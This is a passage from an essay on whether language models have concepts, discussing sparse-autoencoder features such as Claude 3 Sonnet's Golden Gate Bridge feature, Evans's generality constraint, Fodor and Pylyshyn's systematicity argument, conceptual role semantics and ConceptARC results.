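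Conceptual understanding is the lowest of Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers. The next, state-of-the-world understanding, involves connecting features in ways that match the facts, and sometimes keeping track as the facts change. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could read off almost perfectly whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held an opponent's. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, it produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The highest tier, principled understanding, involves finding a rule behind many facts. A small network that learned addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 is 13, began by memorising its examples. It later developed a method that amounts to adding angles around a circle,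 and then answered new sums almost perfectly. Beckmann and Queloz stress that networks use these mechanisms alongside much cruder ones.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz ask whether this feature is sensitive (active when the bridge comes up), whether it is specific (inactive otherwise), whether it affects what the model writes, and whether it can be wrong.

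Templeton and colleagues tested the sensitivity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. They removed any English in brackets, and the feature was still the most active one, on average, in every example. It was also active for pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. These inputs share no pattern of letters, so the feature is abstract in the sense that it goes beyond surface similarity. The result also shows that the model handles all these descriptions partly through one internal state, which correct answers alone could not show.

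Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this was only a basic check, because it is hard to collect a fair sample of every way of mentioning the bridge. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later developed a more systematic test and applied it to Gemma 2. They showed another language model texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that looked easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges could rarely see why a new text had failed to activate a feature. They rated 79% of a sample of these texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of other real examples.

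Some of these gaps may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. A "maths" feature may be inactive for a text about algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature covers it, and the penalty discourages using both. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was lower, on average, in larger autoencoders. The bridge feature comes from the largest of the three autoencoders, so it should be treated with some caution.

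To test specificity, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so a name based on the strongest examples gives false reassurance. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's output.

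That answer is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on where we draw the line between strong and weak. The recognitional account had a similar problem in deciding which conditions count as normal. The evidence so far is still mostly evidence of recognition, except that it comes from an internal state instead of a label.

It is also unclear which feature would be the concept BRIDGE rather than a concept of one famous bridge. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks. Another feature, from the smallest autoencoder, responded to bridges, trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. A person's concept of a bridge might correspond to several of these features together, or to none of them.

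### Effects on what the model writes

Beckmann and Queloz's third test, which goes beyond recognition, is whether the rest of the model uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value. When a user then asked about the model's physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, though it usually replied that it had none.

Later layers clearly respond to this direction in a way that fits its label. But Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that such interventions are somewhat artificial, since a noticeable effect usually requires making the feature more active than it would ever normally be. Other ways of finding directions can also give better control. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features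 directly from groups of units that tend to be active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features were better than those from sparse autoencoders at steering the models' writing towards a chosen topic.

Turning off a feature that is already active is a more natural test. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which it correctly completed with "Sacramento". They then set each active feature to zero in turn. The five that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" were features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. Strong activity was a poor guide to influence,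 since only three of the ten most active features in the Sacramento case were among the ten with the largest effects.

This is better evidence of a concept than the bridge experiment, because the same two features contributed to different answers, as we would expect of representations the model can reuse. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked and that the method was less revealing for some other sentences. Later research has traced such steps in more detail. Grindrod describes a case where a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for capitals and states became active, then a feature for Texas, which made "Austin" more likely.

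Later work has found features that respond to even more varied inputs. Beckmann and Queloz report one for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to code that draws eyes. Researchers have also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a newer model than Claude 3 Sonnet, compares the number of characters so far with the line length to determine where the line should end.

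### Whether the feature can be wrong

Many philosophers hold that a concept must allow for mistakes. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse" has misapplied the concept HORSE. If the concept covered whatever triggered it, she could never be wrong. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the model misapplied the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" when it described itself as the bridge.

That is a weak example, because the experimenters caused the mistake by forcing the feature to be active. A mistake that occurred without intervention would be more convincing. The feature's weak response to Alcatraz is such a mistake only if the feature represents the bridge itself. If it represents San Francisco landmarks, with the bridge as the best example, the response is correct. The same difficulty arose with Fodor's imaginary person who could sort dogs perfectly by their barking.

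Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for the property it represents. An autoencoder finds a direction, but to determine what that direction represents, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Until we know what the bridge feature represents, we can't say which of its responses are errors.

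### Would any good predictor contain such features?

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptical objection to the whole approach. A system that predicts complicated data well will contain internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, because this is how it predicts efficiently. For example, a program that forecasts an ice-cream stall's sales from its past sales alone will probably do better if some number inside it rises and falls with the weather. Finding that number would not show that it is about the weather. Similarly, finding something in a language model that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge would not show that the model represents the bridge.

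They reply first that the bridge feature does more than correlate. According to recent philosophical work on language models, a representation must play a causal role in the relevant behaviour and help explain why the system succeeds. This requirement excludes correlations that the model never uses, and the interventions suggest that the bridge feature does play a causal role. But the number in the ice-cream program also plays a causal role and helps explain why the forecasts are good. The objection is about variables that a predictor uses, so causal role alone cannot answer it.

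Their other reply is about function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because that is why hearts evolved. Some philosophers argue that training gives internal states functions in a similar way, by keeping states that improve the network's output. If training preserved a feature because it tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, tracking the bridge is its function, and being active for something else is an error. This would explain both why the feature is about the bridge and how it could be wrong.

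However, training rewards a language model for predicting text, so a sceptic can say that the feature's function is to track contexts in which words like "suspension" and "San Francisco" are likely to follow. The best answer is that the feature responds to both photographs of the bridge and sentences about it in Greek. These inputs have little in common except the bridge, so the bridge is a natural explanation of why one state is useful for all of them. That makes it plausible that the feature represents the bridge, though it does not rule out that the feature represents something more complicated that covers the same cases.

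Even if the reply succeeds, representing something takes much less than having a concept of it. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on and off, which is what it is there to do, and it can go wrong. It meets the requirements of causal role and function, but few people would say that the thermostat has a concept of warmth. The bridge feature is a much better candidate for a concept because it brings together many different descriptions and the model can connect it with other information. If a concept differs from a simpler representation because it can take part in many different thoughts, we need to know how features combine.

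### Features and combination

There are signs that features combine. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model could represent New York City without a dedicated feature by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Grindrod considers the possibility that features are a basic vocabulary from which a model builds word meanings, so that "king" might combine features such as masculine, royal and leader. Shafran and colleagues found that features for Python and JavaScript merge into a broader one for programming, but this hierarchy of categories does not show that the model can combine any feature with any other.

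Othello-GPT comes closer, since it can represent boards from branches of the game that were missing from its training. But the probes found a separate set of directions for each square, so they did not show that the network has a single representation of "my disc" that it can apply to any square, as a player can.

The Golden Gate Bridge experiments showed that one feature is active for many descriptions of the bridge and can influence what the model writes, but they did not test how features combine. In the linear representation hypothesis, several features can be present together simply by adding their directions. But the order of addition doesn't change the result, so a plain sum, like a classifier's separate scores for "boat" and "bridge", does not record which object is on top.

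## The view that concepts must combine freely

Anyone who can think that the boat is under the bridge can also think that the bridge is under the boat, even if she would never believe it. Some philosophers treat this as a condition on having concepts. They argue that someone who could have the first thought but not the second would not have the concepts BOAT and BRIDGE. On this view, a network might recognise every bridge, and have a feature that responds to bridges in any language, but still lack the concept because it couldn't use that feature in enough other thoughts.

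### Evans's generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the best-known version of this requirement in 1982 and called it the generality constraint. According to this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F, where a and b are particular things, such as a bridge or a person, and F and G are properties, such as being old. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, quotes a passage in which Evans describes the thought that a is F as the point where two series of thoughts cross, one made up of the thinker's possible thoughts about a and the other of her possible thoughts that something is F.

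The two series are like a row and a column in a grid. Here is the grid of an imaginary thinker with three names and three predicates, which are phrases such as "is old" that attribute a property to something:

| | is old | is wet | is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | can think | can think | can think |
| The pier | can think | cannot think | can think |
| The boat | can think | can think | can think |

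She can think that the pier is old and that the boat is wet, but not that the pier is wet, so she violates the constraint.

A thinker who can freely combine 100 names with 50 predicates can form 5,000 thoughts from 150 parts. Learning one more name gives her 50 new thoughts. A relation such as "is older than" gives her another 10,000, since any of the original 100 names can go in either place. If she stored each thought separately, she would need 5,000 items for the original names and predicates, and 50 more for each new name.

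Evans based the constraint on his view that a thought is the joint exercise of separate abilities, not on any saving in storage. Someone who thinks that John is happy exercises an ability to think about John and an ability to think of someone as happy. When she thinks that Harry is happy, she exercises the second ability again. If she could think of nobody but John as happy, and could think nothing else about John, we would have no reason to credit her with two abilities instead of one.

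### How much combination is enough

The generality constraint has several versions, and Clapp and Duhau (2011) show in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that arguments appealing to it have problems when they don't specify which version they use. The strong version requires that each of the thinker's names combine with every predicate. Weaker versions require only that each name combine with a reasonable range of predicates, and each predicate with a reasonable range of names.

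Evans's idea about separate abilities does not clearly support the strong version. People can have two abilities that they cannot exercise together, such as whistling and drinking. Something might likewise prevent our imaginary thinker from combining her ability to think about the pier with her ability to think of things as wet, although she has both. A defender of the strong version can reply that thinking about the pier is unlike whistling, because nobody can do it without thinking something about the pier, so the ability already involves combining. That seems right, but it shows only that the ability must combine with some predicates.

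A more modest argument starts from what it takes to think about a particular thing. Someone who is thinking about the pier, and not just repeating a word, can usually learn more about it, such as how long it is or whether it is open. She must therefore be able to think of it as having a range of properties that she could discover. This argument supports a weak version of the constraint. Being unable to form one combination would not show that she lacks the concept PIER, but she would lack it if all she could ever think about the pier was that it is old.

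The strong version also applies to nonsensical combinations. It implies that someone who can think that Caesar was a general and that seven is a prime number should be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. Evans restricted his constraint to exclude such combinations. Philosophers who favour a restriction argue that a sentence that puts a thing in the wrong category is meaningless, so it expresses no thought.

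Their opponents argue that such sentences seem false rather than meaningless, because we can work out what follows from them. If Caesar were a prime number, he would be greater than one, and some prime number would have crossed the Rubicon. We use consequences like these to understand metaphors. When Macbeth calls life "a walking shadow", we work out what life would be like if it were one.

The case against excluding nonsensical combinations seems stronger, and including them also makes the constraint easier to test. Testers can then check whether a system draws the right conclusions from odd sentences as well as ordinary ones. They also don't have to decide in advance which combinations are nonsense, a decision they could use to excuse almost any gap.

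### Whether insects satisfy the constraint

The philosopher Peter Carruthers writes in *Invertebrate Minds* that some people treat the generality constraint as a condition on having a mind at all. Carruthers thinks invertebrates satisfy it. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), he distinguishes several versions of the constraint and argues that some are poorly motivated, while the others support the claim that invertebrates have genuine concepts.

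Carruthers does not treat every clever insect behaviour as a sign of concepts. The female Australian digger wasp builds a tower above her nest hole, using her body as a yardstick, and stops when the tower is three body lengths high. Carruthers holds that concepts are the building blocks of thought, so this measurement would be a concept of three body lengths only if the wasp could think with it.

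Honeybees are a more promising case, because a returning bee's dance indicates the direction and distance of what it has found. To satisfy the constraint, a bee that can represent nectar 200 metres to the north and water 500 metres to the east would also have to be able to represent water 200 metres to the north and nectar 500 metres to the east. It would not need to think about much else, since a mind with only five names and four predicates satisfies even the strong version if it can have all 20 thoughts. In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues, against Carruthers's earlier work, that bees do not satisfy the constraint.

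The size of the grid matters when we interpret tests of networks, whoever is right about bees. A network that handles all 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes has a full grid, so it combines those parts freely, but it might still be unable to do anything with "red" except apply it to a shape.

### Productivity and systematicity

Evans's constraint is about what it takes to have concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from a similar pattern in human thought but treated the pattern as a fact for theories of the mind to explain. They argued against connectionism, which explains thinking with networks of simple connected units, the predecessors of today's language models. They defended the older "classical" theory that thinking consists of operations on symbols, which combine into larger expressions much as words combine into sentences.

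One argument for the classical theory is that thought is productive, meaning that people can form or understand an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Our grid of 5,000 is not productive, even if it is complete. To go beyond it, a thinker needs parts that can apply to their own results, as "Mary believes that" can apply to a sentence that already contains "John believes that".

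Productivity is hard to prove because each person has only a finite number of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people understand more sentences when they have extra time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit comes from memory and attention rather than knowledge of the language. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland were unpersuaded, partly because people have so much trouble understanding sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no such trouble with other long chains of clauses, such as "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat".

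Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their main argument on systematicity, because it requires only short, ordinary thoughts. Thought is systematic if the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others built from the same parts. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also willing to bet that animals are systematic. They did not expect to find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

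Systematicity also requires each part to mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket" when it means "died". Inference depends on stable meanings too. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" expresses the same relation each time. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, had suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in a can with coffee and a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that merely similar meanings would not guarantee that such inferences were valid.

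### The language with four sentences

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains the argument with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. We might read a as "Ann", b as "Bill" and R as "admires".

The simplest way to build a mind that understands this language is probably to give it a lookup table with four entries, each pairing a sentence with its meaning. The entries are independent, so deleting the one for bRa would leave the other three working as before. A table could hold any of the 16 subsets of the four sentences, including the empty one, and four of these subsets contain exactly three sentences.

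Now suppose that the mind builds sentences from a name for Ann (a), a name for Bill (b), a symbol for admiring (R), and a rule that allows a name on each side of R. With only Ann's name it can form aRa, and with only Bill's it can form bRb. With both it can form all four sentences. If it has no names, or lacks R, it can form none. So only four of the 16 selections are possible, and none of them contains exactly three sentences.

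Suppose we then examine many minds that speak this language and find that they all understand all four sentences. The rule explains why, but on the table theory it is a coincidence that no mind is missing an entry. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this objection to connectionism, arguing that even if a network handled all the right sentences, being a network would not explain why it did.

One weakness of the argument is that a symbol system can have gaps too. We could add a condition that only Ann's name may come first, which would leave just aRa and aRb. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore claim only that symbol systems are systematic "by default", since creating the gap takes an extra condition. A critic could answer that the default depends on which rules we find simple, and that evolution or training may not prefer the same ones. Still, the table differs from the symbol system because it needs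 something extra to prevent a gap.

### The dilemma for neural networks

The argument leaves connectionists with two options. If a network's representations have no reusable parts, its thoughts are like entries in the table, and it will be systematic only by luck. If they have reusable parts, and the network operates on them according to how they fit together, then it is a symbol system running on a network. Connectionism would then describe the machinery that carries out thinking, as electronics describes the machinery that runs a spreadsheet, and would not be a rival theory of thought.

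A network that only adds its features together could still record which object is on top if it had one feature for "boat above", another for "boat below", and two more for the bridge. The sum of "boat below" and "bridge above" differs from the sum of "boat above" and "bridge below", so the network could tell the two scenes apart.

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and object that if the features have no internal structure, "boat above" is no more related to "boat below" than to any other feature. A network could easily have one without the other, and nothing in it would serve as the concept BOAT in both scenes. The same worry applies to Othello-GPT, which has separate directions for each square.

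Smolensky agreed that networks are not automatically systematic but rejected the dilemma. He proposed representing each object in its role by the tensor product of a vector for the object and a vector for the role. If the object's vector counts as a part of the result, this is a new way of taking the second option; otherwise it is a third.

Under the second option, a trained network implements a symbol system. Connectionists might then lose their argument with Fodor and Pylyshyn, but the network would have the reusable parts that compositional concepts require. Only the first option would count against its having such concepts.

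### Doubts about whether language is systematic

Everything so far assumes that human language and thought are systematic, but Johnson argues that language is not. "Put" and "stow" are verbs with similar meanings, but we can say "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Similarly, we can say "The men each read the book" but not "The men every read the book". If systematicity means that words of the same kind are interchangeable, English has many exceptions.

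Systematicity explains nothing if words belong to the same kind only when they are interchangeable everywhere, because words of the same kind are then interchangeable by definition. A defender who replies that "put" and "stow" belong to different kinds therefore needs another way to tell kinds apart. Johnson concludes that systematicity has no clear meaning without an independent theory of the kinds.

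Johnson's examples are less damaging to the systematicity of thought, although he believes that it has similar problems. Everyone knows what "John put his gear" would mean, so the example shows a limit on English grammar rather than on what English speakers can think. The names in "John loves Mary" can also still be swapped. But Johnson's point about kinds applies directly to networks, because a tester who claims that a model fails to combine its concepts has to specify in advance what the parts are and which of them should be interchangeable.

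### Hadley's three levels

Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't specify how a network would have to behave to count as systematic. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, proposed three levels of systematicity, based on how much a network's test sentences differ from those it learned from.

| Level | Training sentences | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John", so each word has already appeared in its position | "Mary loves John" |
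| Quasi | Other sentences with a clause inside them, and simple sentences such as "Jane saw Tom" that have each word of the new clause in its position | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" |
| Strong | "Jane saw Tom", but nothing with Tom as the subject | "Tom saw Jane" |

A weakly systematic model can handle new combinations of words if it has seen each word in every position it occupies in the test. A quasi-systematic model can also handle such words in clauses inside larger sentences, if it has seen sentences with the same structure. A strongly systematic model can use words correctly in positions where it has never seen them. Hadley's 1994 definition of strong systematicity also covers sentences that contain other clauses. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition.

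Hadley argued that people reach the strong level early. He imagined a child at a zoo who hears "Look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one. She has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence, but she uses it as one without further teaching.

The networks he examined fell well short of this, even when their scores were high. Mark St. John and McClelland had built one that worked out who did what in simple sentences. Its ten nouns and ten verbs, with each verb either active or passive, could form 2,000 sentences. The network learned from 1,750 of them and was right about 97% of the other 250. But each noun appeared in each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The network would have missed seeing a noun in a particular position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 in the test, which is extremely unlikely if the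 experimenters chose them at random. The test therefore showed only weak systematicity.

To apply these levels to a trained model, a tester needs to know what was in its training data. A large language model has probably seen almost every common noun as both subject and object, so its success at using these nouns in both roles in ordinary sentences can establish at most the weak level. A tester could instead run something close to the otter test by inventing a noun, introducing it only as an object, and checking whether the model uses it properly as a subject.

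Vegner and colleagues conjecture that a weakly systematic model would not be productive at all, because any sentence longer than those it was trained on must have at least one word in a new position. A quasi-systematic model could handle some longer sentences, and a strongly systematic model could handle all of them.

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, tested networks on a relaxed version of the strong level. The networks learned to turn commands such as "squat twice and crawl opposite left" into sequences of actions. Each command had two slots for verbs. One of the eight verbs never appeared in one of these slots during training, and every test command put it there. The experimenters varied how evenly the verbs were spread across the *other* slot, which they measured by its entropy,

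$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the proportion of training commands with verb $v$ in that slot. The entropy is 0 if the slot always contains the same verb, and 3 if all eight verbs are equally common.

Standard networks did better as the entropy rose, although they were not designed to help them combine parts. The number of different training examples did not explain the improvement. A likely reason is that when one verb always fills a slot, a network can treat the verb and the slot as a single unit, whereas varied examples reward it for separating them. The result weakens the claim that networks need built-in symbols to behave systematically, but it shows that these networks do so only under favourable training conditions.

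### A pattern of behaviour or the reason for it

People who disagree about whether networks are "systematic" often mean different things by the word. Wold and colleagues mean a pattern of behaviour in which a model that has learned certain combinations also handles certain others. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant that this pattern holds because thoughts share parts. The table with four entries is systematic only in the first sense. Goodale and Mascarenhas use this distinction to argue that a network trained by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge even if its behaviour had been perfect.

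Behaviour can still be evidence of shared parts, depending on what the test demands. In an example Vegner and colleagues take from animal research, experimenters show an animal two red shapes and ask it to choose the pair that matches, either two blue shapes or a red one and a blue one. Some animals solve such tasks by responding to how much variety a set contains, without comparing the relations between its members, even though choosing the blue pair seems to require the concept SAME. Similarly, a model's success with new sentences is good evidence of shared parts only if the tester has ruled out easier ways of getting them right.

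Failure is also ambiguous, because a model might have the right parts but be unable to use them in a particular test if a later stage of processing interferes. It would be even more interesting if a model passed a demanding test without having shared parts, since this would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that systematic behaviour requires them. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers have to look inside the model in all these cases.

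Suppose a network understands all four sentences in the language, and an experimenter changes whatever it uses to represent Ann in "Ann admires Bill" so that it represents Carol instead. If the network has a shared representation of Ann, the same change should work in all three sentences that mention her and have no effect on "Bill admires Bill". If it has a table, each entry will need its own change.

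An experiment like this would not tell us why every human mind is systematic, or whether another network of the same design would be. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends on why human minds are systematic, and a network that becomes systematic only after varied training may never satisfy them. But whether *this* network has a concept of Ann that it can combine with others depends on how it works now, not on whether its design made that inevitable.

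## The view that concepts show in use across many tasks

A person with the concept BRIDGE can explain what a bridge is, pick one out, infer that a closed bridge means a longer walk, and object when someone calls a pier a bridge. On the view that concepts show in use, having a concept means having a range of abilities like these, and no single one is enough. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) lists abilities including categorising, discriminating, combining, inferring and communicating, and notes that a system can have some without others. For example, it might sort things into broad categories but be unable to distinguish similar ones.

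A thinker could satisfy the generality constraint and still lack most of these abilities. She might be able to form every thought in her grid but draw no conclusions from any of them.

### Conceptual role

According to conceptual role semantics, the meaning of a concept is its role in thinking, which includes what leads someone to apply it and what they infer from it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain the idea with an example from Ned Block. Newton's law *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Someone who understands it knows that the same push will accelerate a heavy trolley less than a light one. Connections like this make people's thoughts about force meaningful, even though most people know very little about what force ultimately is.

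Piantadosi and Hill argue that even everyday concepts work this way. Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could have glass stamps, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. They would all be stamps because people pay for them to have letters delivered. When credit cards were introduced, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with a credit card.

This view is a reply to a well-known argument that models trained only on text cannot learn meanings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages until it can use their words correctly. It still couldn't find a coconut if it needed one, because nothing has connected the word to the object. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept, but they treat the connection to objects as an optional part of a concept's role, since people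 can think about a perpetual motion machine, which can't exist.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain how text could teach a model conceptual roles. People's concepts shape what they write, much as gravity shapes the moon's movement, and physicists worked out a theory of gravity partly from that movement. The analogy shows only that such learning is possible. Whether a particular model has learned these roles depends, in their view, on how its internal states interact. For instance, a state means AND only if it combines with states for TRUE and FALSE in the right way.

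### The problem of holism

If a concept's meaning depends on its connections, we need to know which connections count. Suppose Ann thinks that some stamps are digital and Bill thinks that all stamps are paper. If every belief about stamps helps to fix the concept, Ann and Bill have different concepts, and Bill isn't contradicting Ann when he says that no stamp is digital. It would also be impossible to learn anything about stamps without acquiring a new concept. This is the problem of holism, and it affects real people. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews evidence that people differ markedly over what defines a concept and what falls under it, and that they are largely unaware of these differences.

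One solution is to count only the essential connections, such as the one between stamps and paying for delivery. But it is hard to say which connections are essential, and the glass and online stamps show how easily we can be wrong about them. The other solution, which Piantadosi and Hill seem to favour, is to accept that roles can overlap to different degrees. They point out that people had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew it was H<sub>2</sub>O, and that the discovery made the concept richer.

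On this second approach, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a network has the concept BRIDGE, but researchers can measure how closely the concept's role in the network matches its role in humans. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, asked language models to name things from descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", and compared how each model's internal states for different concepts were related. Models whose relations were closer to those in LLaMA3-70B, a strong model from Meta, tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests (a correlation of 0.83). We would expect this if relations between concepts help models to use them. However, larger models with more training tended both to match LLaMA3-70B more closely and to perform better, so the relations may not be the cause of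 the better performance.

### Shea's labels and Fisher's objection

In *Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes a concept from the information connected with it. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, explains this using the concept LAVENDER. Someone can infer from the premise that lavender is a purple plant that some plants are purple, without drawing on any memory of lavender. But when she wonders whether to plant some by her front door, she may imagine how it would look there, recall its scent, and remember that it grows well in sunny places.

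Shea explains concepts as labels that thinkers hold in working memory. A thinker can combine the label for lavender with other labels in reasoning, and can also use it to call up stored sights, smells, movements and feelings. He compares concepts to "plug and play" devices because the same label works with many different mental systems. His account may also help with holism. If the label can stay the same while the information behind it changes, two people can share the concept of a stamp and still disagree about stamps.

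Fisher argues that language models fail this test. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing these things. They also seem to have nothing like a long-term memory of facts about lavender. They produce a likely continuation of the text, which happens to express facts because the people who wrote the training text knew them.

Her claim about the senses is no longer true of many models. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded to both photographs and text. This falls short of what Shea describes, because recognising a picture is different from calling up an image to solve a problem. But someone born without a sense of smell can have the concept LAVENDER, so a thinker can have a concept without every kind of information that other people have about it. It is hard to say how much a system can lack before its label stops being a concept.

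Her claim about memory looks wrong. LLaMA3-70B named the thing described about 80% of the time after seeing one example of the task, and 89% of the time after 24. The descriptions don't contain the answers, so the model must have stored the connection during training. Xu and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a wrong label, such as a random word. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples about other things, it increasingly gave the right word. A system that only continued the pattern in the prompt would have had nowhere to get that word.

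Evidence also comes from inside models, where features for Kobe Bryant and Texas helped to name state capitals. This looks like recall, even though the facts are spread across the network's weights instead of being stored separately. The models' memory differs from ours in one important way, since an ordinary conversation doesn't change those weights.

### One concept in many variations

If a system shows that it has a concept by using it across many tasks, testing it on one kind of example isn't enough. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and a colleague made this argument in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022). They warned that people who see a machine recognise one instance of a concept tend to assume it would understand others, as a person would. They proposed choosing a concept and testing systems on it in many different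 situations.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tested the use of concepts across many tasks with puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the rule is to keep only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it is to keep lines that point the same way.

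People solved 91% of the test grids on average, with three attempts at each, and at least 83% for every concept. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, averaged 19%. The program that had won a competition on ARC puzzles averaged 51% by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written operations. The human average is probably slightly too high, because the researchers excluded 67 of the 482 participants for giving nonsensical explanations or failing very easy puzzles.

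Those machine scores are now out of date. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), by Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering. With one attempt per grid, o3 solved 77%, compared with 73% for people.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had used, and compared these rules with those people had given in the earlier experiment. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest objects, using the numbers that stood for colours to break ties. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

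An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the objects in an example cover 2, 5, 6 and 3 squares, from top to bottom. Both rules remove the 2-square and 3-square objects. If the objects in the test grid cover 6, 2, 3 and 5 squares, in the same order, the intended rule removes the 6-square and 5-square objects, while the other rule removes the 2-square and 3-square objects. The rules can also agree on the test grid, and then a correct answer doesn't show which one the solver used.

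About 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The models received the grids as lists of numbers, while people saw pictures, and people given only numbers might also look for patterns in them. Nearly a fifth of the rules people gave with correct answers were also too unclear to classify. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score above the human average while solving the puzzles differently from people.

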